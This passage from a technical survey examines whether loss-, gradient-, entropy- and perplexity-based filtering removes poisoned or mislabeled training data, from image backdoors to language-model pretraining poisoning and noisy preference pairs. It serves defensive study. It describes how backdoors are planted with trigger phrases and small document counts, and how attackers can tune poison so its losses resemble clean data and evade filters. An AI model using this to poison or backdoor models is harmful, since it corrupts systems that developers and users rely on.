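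The paper conjectures that the model had already learned to refuse requests during safety training, so the planted refusals were not unlikely outputs. If so, the poison had low loss without using extreme inputs or first shifting the model's fit. It does harm by training the model to give a familiar response to new requests.

### Attacks on one group

A planted group doesn't need to outweigh the whole dataset if the attacker only wants to change predictions for part of it. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks meant to make a classifier fail on one naturally occurring group, such as similar-looking images or people with the same education, race and gender, while leaving its accuracy elsewhere unchanged. Unlike backdoor attacks, they don't need a trigger in the targeted inputs.

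In the basic form of the attack, the attacker collects new examples from the group and gives them all the same wrong label. The attacker needs data similar to the training set, but not the training set itself.

Planting 126 images in a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000, about 0.5% of the set, raised the error on one especially vulnerable group to 74%. Accuracy on the other images stayed close to that of the clean model. On census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, planting one example for every real member of a group raised the error on that group by an average of 14.8 percentage points across the ten worst-affected groups.

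Loss is a poor guide to which points are planted because they can form a large share of a group while remaining a tiny share of the data. If the network can't distinguish the planted members of a group from the real ones, and predicts each label with a probability equal to its frequency in the group, then the more common the planted label is in the group, the lower the loss on the planted points.

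| Planted points per real member | Loss of real members | Loss of planted points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

With one planted point per real member of a group, the real and planted points have equal losses. This is the argument for the one-half limit applied to a single group. With two planted points per real member, a method that ranks by loss discards the group's real members first. If the group is small, the overall corruption rate is tiny in every row, so estimating it accurately doesn't prevent this.

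Jagielski, Severi and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that models that decide locally, such as nearest-neighbor classifiers, are inherently vulnerable to subpopulation attacks. They also tested existing defenses, including TRIM, ITLM and SEVER, and report that all have limitations against these attacks.

A defender may catch the weaker versions. In the first row, the planted points still have the higher loss, so trimming could remove them if few other points have losses that high. But correctly labeled points from rare or difficult groups often have equally high losses.

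### Filtering extreme inputs before LTS

A low-loss point can still strongly influence the fit if its input is extreme, so one defense is to remove points with extreme inputs before fitting. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, show that this filtering extends the guarantees for several regression methods to an adversary who corrupts both inputs and responses.

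The guarantee for select-and-refit rounds requires that no small group of points have too much influence on the fit. Without the filter, a single extreme enough input violates this condition. The filter removes points until the remaining inputs vary about equally in every direction. Pensia and colleagues prove that the condition then holds with high probability, so the existing analysis of trimming applies to the remaining data.

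They assume that the clean inputs have mean zero, a known covariance and bounded fourth moments, and that the noise is independent of the inputs. The sample size must be at least of order d log d. If the noise has k bounded moments, for some k of at least two, the error of LTS after filtering is of order

σ · (d log d / n + ε + log(1/τ) / n)^(1/2 − 1/k)

with probability at least 1 − τ.

With unlimited data, this leaves an error of order σε^(1/2 − 1/k). At ε = 1% and ignoring constants, the error is 0.32σ if the noise has four bounded moments and 0.18σ if it has eight, and it approaches 0.1σ as the number of moments grows. With only two bounded moments, the exponent is zero, so the bound is of order σ at any corruption rate.

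Huber regression does better after the same filter. For Gaussian inputs, it achieves the same rate as when only the responses are corrupt, about 0.021σ at ε = 1%. LTS can also come close to the optimal error with a further step that applies a robust mean estimate to the fitted model's errors.

Knowing the covariance is a strong assumption. If the covariance is unknown but within a factor of two of the identity matrix, the guarantee for Huber regression weakens to order σ√ε, or 0.1σ when ε is 1%. There is evidence that efficient algorithms of a broad class need about d² samples to do better, where d is the number of features. For the house-price dataset in the TRIM experiments, which has 275 features, that would be roughly 76,000 points, again ignoring constants.

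The filter uses only the inputs, so it also removes genuine observations whose inputs are extreme. In the five-point example, it would drop the observation at x = 10 even if its response were correct, and such points can be the most informative in a dataset. Pensia and colleagues quote the statistician Peter Huber, who doubted that high-breakdown regression was the right way to handle leverage points. He wrote that when the data contain sizable minority groups, the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them."

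Filtering doesn't help against poisoned points with ordinary inputs. In the mean example, every input equals 1, so the filter removes nothing and the error stays at 0.28.

### Ranking by gradient instead of loss

SEVER (*Sever*, 2018) looks for points that have an unusual effect on the gradient. After each fit, it computes the gradient of every point's loss, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes points whose gradients lie far out in that direction, and fits the model again.

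The five-point example with a bad point at (10, 0) shows the advantage of ranking by gradient size instead of loss. At the first fitted slope of 0.23, ranking by loss discards the clean point (4, 4). The gradient is proportional to the input times the residual, a product of size 23.1 at the bad point and 12.3 at (4, 4). Ranking by gradient therefore discards the bad point, and the next fit gives the correct slope.

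If the clean points' gradients have a spread of at most σ in every direction, SEVER is guaranteed to return a model at which the average gradient over the clean points is within order σ√ε of zero. This limits how far the poison can move the model, even if SEVER misses some poisoned points.

Ranking by gradient offers no advantage over ranking by loss when all the inputs have the same size. In the mean example, the gradient is proportional to the distance from the current mean, so both rankings put the points in the same order, and repeated trimming by either one ends at 0.28.

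A small set of trusted points can help where neither ranking does. DUTI, another defense that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested, looks for training points that conflict with the trusted ones. With trusted sets about 3% as large as the training set, it performed well on three of their four datasets. It did poorly on the house-price data, where the trusted set had only eight points.

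## Backdoor points, whose loss can fall faster than that of clean points

The planted points in a backdoor attack only have to make the network associate the trigger with one output. In experiments, networks have learned this association before the ordinary classes under some attacks and after them under others. Trimming high-loss points helps only when the network learns the trigger later.

### A backdoor that trimming removed

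Shen and Sanghavi tested ITLM on CIFAR-10 by drawing a small X or L on images from one class and labeling them as another. The marked images made up 5% of the target class, or about 250 of the 50,000 training images. ITLM discarded 2% of the data in each round, about four times the number of marked images. They ran four rounds with early stopping, then one round of full training.

They repeated the test with four pairs of classes. After ordinary training, the network assigned between 96.3% and 98.1% of marked test images to the target class. ITLM reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3%. Accuracy on unmarked test images stayed at about 90% throughout.

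Shen and Sanghavi report poor performance without early stopping, though they give no figures. This fits their finding that networks do better on clean images than on backdoor images early in training.

### Triggers that the network learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the average loss of the clean and poisoned images during training. In every case, the loss of the poisoned images fell much faster than that of the clean images. For six of the nine attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs.

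They argue that this is a basic weakness of backdoors. Clean data always include some difficult images, whereas the poisoned images all share a trigger that the attacker has made easy to learn. Their defense, also called anti-backdoor learning, therefore looks for poison among the points with the lowest loss:

1. Train for 20 epochs. Whenever a point's loss is below 0.5, reverse its gradient so that training pushes the loss back up.
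2. Set aside the 1% of points with the lowest loss as suspected poison.
3. Train for another 60 epochs on all the data, including the suspects, to restore accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, lower the loss on the other points and raise it on the suspects.

The reversal in the first step keeps the loss of clean points near 0.5, while the loss of poisoned points tends to drop lower. In a test with BadNets, an attack that adds a small fixed pattern to each poisoned image, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned. Without the reversal, many clean images also had very low loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, and the poisoned share fell to 26%, still above the 10% expected from a random choice.

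When Li and colleagues removed the 500 suspect images and retrained the network from scratch, trigger success was still 100%, because 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images remained. Raising the loss on the same 500 images reduced trigger success to 3.0%. The poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so unlearning the association on a few of them weakens it for the rest.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defense reduced average trigger success from 97.7% to 7.7%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 29.8% after the defense. When half of the training data was poisoned, it reduced the success of BadNets to 5.0% while still setting aside only 1% of the data.

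### What decides the direction

Li and colleagues point out that ITLM was tested only against simple BadNets attacks. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because BadNets was also one of the nine attacks in which they found that the network learned the poisoned images quickly. A more obvious difference is the number of poisoned images, which was 5,000 in their experiments and 250 in ITLM's. In a separate test with BadNets, they found that the loss of poisoned images fell faster at a poisoning rate of 5% than at 1%, and faster still at 10%.

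A linear classifier shows how the number of poisoned images can reverse the order. Suppose there are ten classes, including "frog", with 5,000 images each, and each image contains a class pattern of strength 1. The attacker takes m images evenly from the other nine classes, adds a trigger of strength s to each, and relabels them all "frog". A truck with the trigger now contains two conflicting signals. The classifier learns to associate the class pattern with "truck" from nearly 5,000 clean trucks, and the trigger with "frog" from m poisoned images.

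If the weights start at zero, the first small training step lowers the loss of a triggered truck more than that of a clean one when

0.9ms² > 5,000 − 2m/9.

The left side depends on s squared because the trigger's strength affects both the change in the weights and the image's score computed from those weights. Doubling s therefore has the same effect on the left side as planting four times as many images.

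| Trigger strength s | Poisoned images needed for the lower loss | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4,500 | 8.9% |
| 2 | about 1,300 | 2.6% |
| 4 | about 340 | 0.7% |

In this model, 250 backdoor images start with a higher loss than clean images unless the trigger is almost five times as strong as the class pattern, while 5,000 start with a lower loss even when the two are equally strong. A real network is more complicated, so the exact thresholds mean little.

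The calculation also depends on the attacker changing the labels. If the attacker adds the trigger to real frogs and leaves their labels alone, the trigger and the class pattern both indicate "frog", and the poisoned images have the lower loss from the start. But some clean-label attacks also distort the image, which can hide its class pattern and raise the early loss. The evidence is mixed, since one of the two clean-label attacks among Li and colleagues' nine reached almost zero loss within two epochs and the other took longer.

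The order of poisoned and clean losses can also change during training. Early on, a small group of poisoned images can have unusually high loss, and cross-entropy then gives them more weight than well-fitted clean images. Because they share a trigger, learning it lowers all their losses together, and these may fall below the losses of difficult clean images. With more training, the clean losses approach zero too, and the poisoned losses may no longer stand out.

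### Trimming from the wrong end

The next table shows what happens to the share of poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000 if they all have either the highest or the lowest losses.

| Poisoned images | Their losses | After discarding the highest 2% | After discarding the highest 20% | After discarding the lowest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (0.50%) | Highest | 0% | 0% | 0.51% |
| 250 (0.50%) | Lowest | 0.51% | 0.63% | 0% |
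| 5,000 (10%) | Lowest | 10.2% | 12.5% | 8.2% |

When the poisoned images have low loss, trimming the high-loss images raises the share of poison only a little, but it leaves every poisoned image in place, which is often enough for the attack to succeed. In tests by Li and colleagues, four of six attacks had nearly 100% success with only 0.5% of the data poisoned.

### Several attacks in one dataset

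A dataset collected from the internet may contain backdoors from several attackers. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once. Each attack poisoned between 25 and 1,500 images, for a total of about 8% of the data. The losses of the poisoned images did not all move in the same direction, as four of the attacks show.

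| Attack | Loss compared with clean images | Trigger success without a defense | With anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | Higher throughout | 35.0% | 71.3% |
| Small patch | Similar | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Narcissus, an optimized pattern on 25 images | Higher, then lower | 99.9% | 5.0% |
| Pattern in the image's frequencies | Higher, then lower | 100.0% | 14.9% |

Anti-backdoor learning stopped only the two attacks in the table whose images ended with lower loss than the clean images. The other three attacks still had success rates between 63% and 100%. Alex and colleagues suggest that the lowest-loss points can all come from one attack, so the defense never sets aside images from the others.

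Even for a single trigger, the number of poisoned images could also determine whether they were easier or harder to learn than clean ones. Images poisoned by blending in random noise were harder to learn than clean ones at low poisoning rates and easier at high rates. At some rate in between, the two should be about equally easy to learn, and Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose the poisoning rate to achieve this.

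Differences in training setup may also matter. Alex and colleagues found that when the small patch was the only attack and 1% of the data was poisoned, the attack still succeeded 92.4% of the time with anti-backdoor learning. Li and colleagues report a 3.0% success rate for BadNets, a similar attack, at the same poisoning rate. The two teams used different networks and optimizers, among other differences, and the published results do not show which difference caused the gap.

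### Keeping the uncertain points

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) reverses small-loss selection. It starts from coreset selection, the search for a small part of a dataset that trains a model almost as well as the whole. Several of the usual criteria favor points that are difficult for the network, so they should leave out most poisoned points if the network learns those quickly.

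One such criterion, EL2N, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, summed over many epochs. Zhao and Wressnegger used it to keep the points with the largest totals from a version of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. When the poison used Blend, an attack that faintly overlays a second picture, the trigger succeeded only 2% to 6% of the time on a network trained on the kept points. When it used WaNet, which slightly warps the image, EL2N failed to exclude the poison and trigger success stayed high. The dataset, network and poisoning rate were the same, so the type of trigger also affects how well this kind of error separates poisoned points from clean ones.

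EL2N has another drawback for a defender who also expects ordinary labeling mistakes. Mislabeled points usually have large errors early in training, so a rule that keeps the points with the largest errors would tend to keep them. The defender would need to discard high-loss points to remove labeling mistakes and low-loss points to remove backdoors.

Zhao and Wressnegger obtained better results with entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is without using the recorded label. Suppose the network gives a triggered truck labeled "frog" a 97% probability of being a truck and a 3% probability of being a frog. Its loss is 3.5 and its entropy is 0.13. Once the network learns the trigger, the probabilities may be reversed, which lowers the loss to 0.03 but leaves the entropy at 0.13. Entropy can be low both before and after the network learns the trigger, although it rises in between, so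 it may be less sensitive than loss to the order of learning.

Measuring entropy at a single epoch was unreliable, and the entropy gap between clean and poisoned points shrank late in training. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore rescale the entropies to run from 0 to 1 in each epoch and average them over 40 epochs. After each of these epochs, they train the network on softened labels for the most uncertain points, which keeps those points uncertain and widens the gap.

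In tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the method kept between 54% and 58% of the data, and at most 0.54% of the kept points were poisoned. A network trained on them had an average trigger success of 1.8%, and its accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defense. Anti-backdoor learning left an average trigger success of 25.6% in the same tests. Its trigger success against WaNet averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between runs.

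Adaptive Blend was the most successful attack against the new method, with a success rate of 5.7%. It hides half of the trigger in each training image and makes the trigger stronger at test time. Against anti-backdoor learning, it succeeded 62.4% of the time. This counts against Li and colleagues' argument that a trigger must be easy to learn for a backdoor to work, because an attacker can train the network on a weak version of the trigger and later use a strong one.

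### What a defender can learn from loss

A defender who does not know the attack cannot tell from the losses alone which points to discard. Low loss alone is not evidence of poison, since even a clean dataset has a lowest-loss 1%. Treating those points as poisoned can lower accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger found that anti-backdoor learning reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 83.4%, although Li and colleagues had reported a drop of less than one percentage point.

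Accuracy on ordinary held-out data does not help the defender choose between the two ends of the loss ranking, because a backdoor hardly changes that accuracy. The defender would need triggered inputs to see the difference, but does not know the trigger.

Discarding points with unusually high or unusually low losses defends against more attacks. Alex and colleagues compare each point's loss over many epochs with the losses of 250 trusted clean images and reject the 40% of points that differ most, in either direction. In the test with seven attacks, the method reduced average trigger success from 81.1% to 8.0%. But on a dataset of traffic signs, it also rejected 52.5% of the clean images in the rarest tenth of the classes, compared with 25.5% of those in the most common tenth.

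Loss is therefore more useful for choosing which points to inspect than which to delete. If many points with the same recorded label suddenly reach very low loss in the first few epochs, they may share a trigger. Points whose losses stay high and then fall together may also share one. A dataset that shows neither pattern may still contain a backdoor, because an attacker can choose the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger so that the losses of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones.

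## Small-loss selection in language-model training

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss on a text is the sum or average of its token losses. A selection rule can therefore rank either whole texts or single tokens by loss.

Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. In a single pass, the model computes its loss on a text before training on it, so it cannot have memorized the text unless the data contain copies. But if small-loss selection drops a text, there is no later round in which to reconsider it. The cutoff also has to change during the pass as the model improves.

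High loss has more possible causes in language-model training than in image classification. A wrong date, text in a rare dialect and a correct fact the model has not yet learned can all have the same loss, and the last is what training should teach.

### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, applied trimming to models that write headlines. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large news dataset, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the accompanying text, such as the day of the week. Training a model to predict such details teaches it to invent them. The headlines with missing facts had an average total loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

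Their method, loss truncation, has three parts:

1. Train on all the data first, because early losses are uninformative and even a headline with an invented fact can teach grammar.
2. Every 10,000 examples, set the cutoff at the (1 − β) quantile of the last 10,000 losses.
3. Take gradient steps only on examples with losses below the cutoff.

Kang and Hashimoto prove that the squared total variation distance between the model's distribution and the human one is at most

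½ · KL + 2β + β²

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits the kept data. Without trimming, a single reference text to which the model gives zero probability makes the divergence infinite. But the squared distance can never exceed one, so the bound is informative only for β below about 41%. The headline experiment used β = 60%, where the bound is at least 1.56, so the case for the method there rests on its results.

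In those results, the score rose modestly from 0.55 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 means a classifier cannot tell the model's headlines from human ones. The quality component rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

Crowd workers also rated how well the article supported each headline. Loss truncation scored 3.79, human headlines 3.63, and an ordinary model using beam search, a standard way of finding probable outputs, 3.51. The human score is lower partly because many of the original headlines add facts that are not in the article. But to get 3.79, Kang and Hashimoto also generated many headlines and chose among the most probable tenth, which reduced the diversity score to 0.12.

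### One wrong token in a long text

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested loss truncation on five datasets for summarizing or simplifying text. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or, for medical text, a condition that was missing from the source. Loss truncation reduced the share of such outputs from 69.3% to 42.7% on Cochrane medical summaries, but only from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries.

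The losses explain much of this. After one epoch, training examples with unsupported details had higher average losses than the others, but on four of the five datasets the gap was below 0.05. On Cochrane, the average token loss was 1.59 for unsupported details and 0.33 for supported ones. Changing one token in a 50-token summary from supported to unsupported would therefore raise the summary's average loss by only about 0.025. Ordinary variation in the losses of the other 49 tokens easily hides a difference that small.

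Flores and Cohan therefore ranked examples by the loss on names, numbers and similar tokens alone. This cut the hallucination rate to 20.6% on Cochrane, although the summaries shared much less wording with the reference summaries. The new ranking did slightly worse than the original on three of the other datasets. On XSum, unsupported details had a lower average loss than supported ones, so no cutoff on that loss could have worked well.

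Checking training text against its source sometimes worked better than loss truncation. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, deleting every training sentence with an unsupported detail reduced the hallucination rate to 32.0%, compared with 58.8% for loss truncation. This check is possible because each summary comes with its source article.

### Preference pairs with the wrong winner

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model toward answers that people prefer. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer recorded as the better. If M is the score of that answer minus the score of the other, the usual loss is

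log(1 + e^(−M))

In a mislabeled pair, the worse answer is labeled as the better one, which reverses the sign of M. If the model scores the better answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 when the label is correct and 2.13 when it is wrong. If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69 either way, so it can't be used to tell whether the label is correct.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted co-teaching to this problem. Their method, collaborative reward modeling (CRM), trains two reward models as follows:

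1. At the start of each epoch, sort all the pairs by M under one of the models, largest first.
2. Go through the sorted pairs in batches. Each model selects the share 1 − β of the batch with the lowest loss.
3. Each model takes a gradient step on the pairs that the other selected.
4. After training, use whichever model does better on held-out pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used two 3-billion-parameter models and randomly flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the training pairs, with β set to 20%, 20% and 30% respectively. Each cell below gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly with ordinary training, followed by the percentage with CRM. RewardBench is a separate test set.

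| Training data | Test pairs | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Same source | 68.1 / 72.4 | 66.5 / 70.4 | 60.0 / 61.1 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 / 77.6 | 65.8 / 76.2 | 64.4 / 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 72.6 / 73.6 | 67.3 / 71.7 | 62.6 / 64.1 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 / 74.6 | 70.2 / 74.0 | 66.5 / 72.1 |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9 / 86.2 | 69.4 / 78.8 | 60.6 / 69.4 |

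CRM did better in every comparison, but not all of the gain comes from removing flipped pairs. With HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, the gain on RewardBench was 11.1 points with no flips and 9.9 points with 40% of pairs flipped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original data already contain unreliable pairs, and they cite an estimate of 20% to 30% for HH-RLHF. In one high-loss pair, the answer recorded as the winner misunderstood a question about the word "antisocial", while the losing answer defined the word.

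They also tested parts of the method separately, again on HH-RLHF with 40% flips.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.4 |
| One model, filtering by its own loss | 67.6 |
| One model, sorted pairs, nothing discarded | 71.5 |
| Two models exchanging pairs, no sorting | 72.3 |
| Full CRM | 74.4 |

Sorting alone thus produced about seven of the ten points. It also makes discarding less effective, because it moves the flipped pairs into the last batches. If the sort were perfect, the last 40% of the batches would contain only flipped pairs, and discarding 30% of every batch would leave the overall corruption rate at 40%.

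The loss separated these errors well. When 40% of the pairs were flipped, flipped pairs made up 83% of the 40% with the highest loss under CRM, and 78% under an ordinary reward model. But random flips are easier to find than systematic errors, such as those of annotators who consistently favor long answers. Where people really disagree, discarding high-loss pairs also tends to remove the minority's judgments.

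Zhang and colleagues also applied the exchange to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Across nine combinations of task and error rate, CRM won 76.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and the best alternative won 71.6%. *TREND* (2025) uses three reward models instead of two in preference-based reinforcement learning, and these also select low-loss pairs for one another.

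### Choosing high excess loss instead

Some methods for choosing training text select examples that the model does not yet predict well. *Rho-1* (2024) scores each token by its excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the loss of a reference model trained beforehand on a smaller set of high-quality text. The current model then trains only on the tokens with the highest scores.

| Token | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Small-loss rule | Excess-loss rule |
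|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common phrase the model already knows | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Keep | Drop |
| A correct step in a calculation | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Drop | Keep |
| A random typing error | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | Drop | Drop |

The rules give different results for the calculation, which is difficult for the current model but learnable. Small-loss selection treats it like the typing error because it uses only the current model's loss, which is high for both. The reference loss provides the information needed to tell them apart, much as checked labels do for MentorNet.

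Excess loss is the better criterion when a trustworthy reference model covers the subject. If the reference model was not trained on a rare language, it also gives correct sentences in that language a high loss, and the rule may drop them as noise. Small-loss selection makes more sense when there is no such reference model, most high losses come from errors, and the clean data are repetitive enough that losing the difficult examples does little harm. Randomly flipped labels in a large preference dataset come close to meeting these conditions, but pretraining on varied text does not.

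The reference model also affects whether the rule favors poisoned examples. If it was not trained on the trigger, it gives the planted continuation a high loss, so the excess loss is low both before and after the current model learns the backdoor. A reference model trained on the poison would give that continuation a low loss, and the rule would favor the poisoned examples until the current model had learned the backdoor.

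### When 250 documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Every model trained with 250 of these documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

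The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples an attack needed.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Almost any trim fraction exceeds that corruption rate, so the success of trimming depends on where the poison ranks by loss. If it had the highest losses in the corpus, discarding 0.001% of the tokens would remove all of it. If its losses were typical, a defender would have to discard 60% of the corpus to reduce 250 documents to 100, and an attacker could offset that by planting 625 documents instead of 250.

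*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) concludes that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must find almost all of the poison. For example, if an attacker plants 10,000 documents and a filter finds 99% of them, 100 remain. The paper's own attack used far more poison, 0.1% of the tokens, and its backdoors survived later training on clean data.

Souly and colleagues leave defenses such as data filtering to future work. Their gibberish documents should be fairly easy to filter out, because no model can predict random tokens, even after it has learned to produce them. They also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. The planted text for that backdoor can be fluent, which makes it much harder to detect.

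### Direct tests of loss filtering

Several teams have tested loss filters on poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted 100 examples among roughly 5,000 used to train a model to follow instructions. Each was a negative text that mentioned James Bond but was labeled positive. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of new negative texts that mentioned him.

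How well the filter worked depended on when they measured the loss.

| Model used to compute the losses | Share of data to discard to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

After six epochs, the filter performed slightly worse than random selection because the model had memorized the poison. When Wan and colleagues discarded 6.3% of the data and retrained, misclassification fell to 35.2% and validation accuracy fell by 3.0%. A loss filter is unusually well suited to detecting this attack because the poisoned examples have plainly wrong labels and tend to be texts that a similar model rates as strongly negative.

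The same kind of filter did no better than chance against the planted refusals in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which studies backdoors in training data offered as a way to raise benchmark scores, found the ranking reversed, with poisoned examples tending to have lower losses than clean ones. After two epochs on poisoned data, the chance that a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one was 2.9% for exam questions and 0.0% for two other tasks. Discarding high-loss examples would therefore remove almost only clean data.

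Wan and colleagues also measured loss after two epochs, so the number of passes alone cannot explain the opposite results. The 2026 paper reports that its poisoned examples tended to have lower scores, so a filter that discarded the examples with the lowest losses would have caught them. As with image backdoors, a defender would have to know in advance whether poisoned examples will have higher or lower losses.

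### Perplexity filters

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Defenders usually compute it with a separate language model that was not trained on the suspect data, so memorization does not lower it. But it mainly measures how predictable the wording is, so a fluent false statement can have low perplexity.

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), inspecting the 622 training examples with the highest perplexity, out of 6,970, revealed 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. That is about four times as many as a random search would find, but it misses most of the poison, partly because complex clean sentences also have high perplexity. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that finding 80% of the poison in a set of movie reviews would require inspecting about 20,000 examples.

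Later attacks use more fluent text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions, while flagging examples at random at the same rate would have caught about 5%.

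Filters can still stop undisguised poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a standard text-quality classifier rated all of the paper's planted pretraining texts as low quality. The paper also proposes a perplexity filter, but the evidence for it is weaker because the texts' average perplexity of 8.6 is not obviously abnormal.

Stricter filtering of web text has a drawback beyond the lost data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) warns that large-scale rule-based filters miss many bad documents and can erase the experiences of marginalized people. Checking documents by hand is virtually impossible at that scale.
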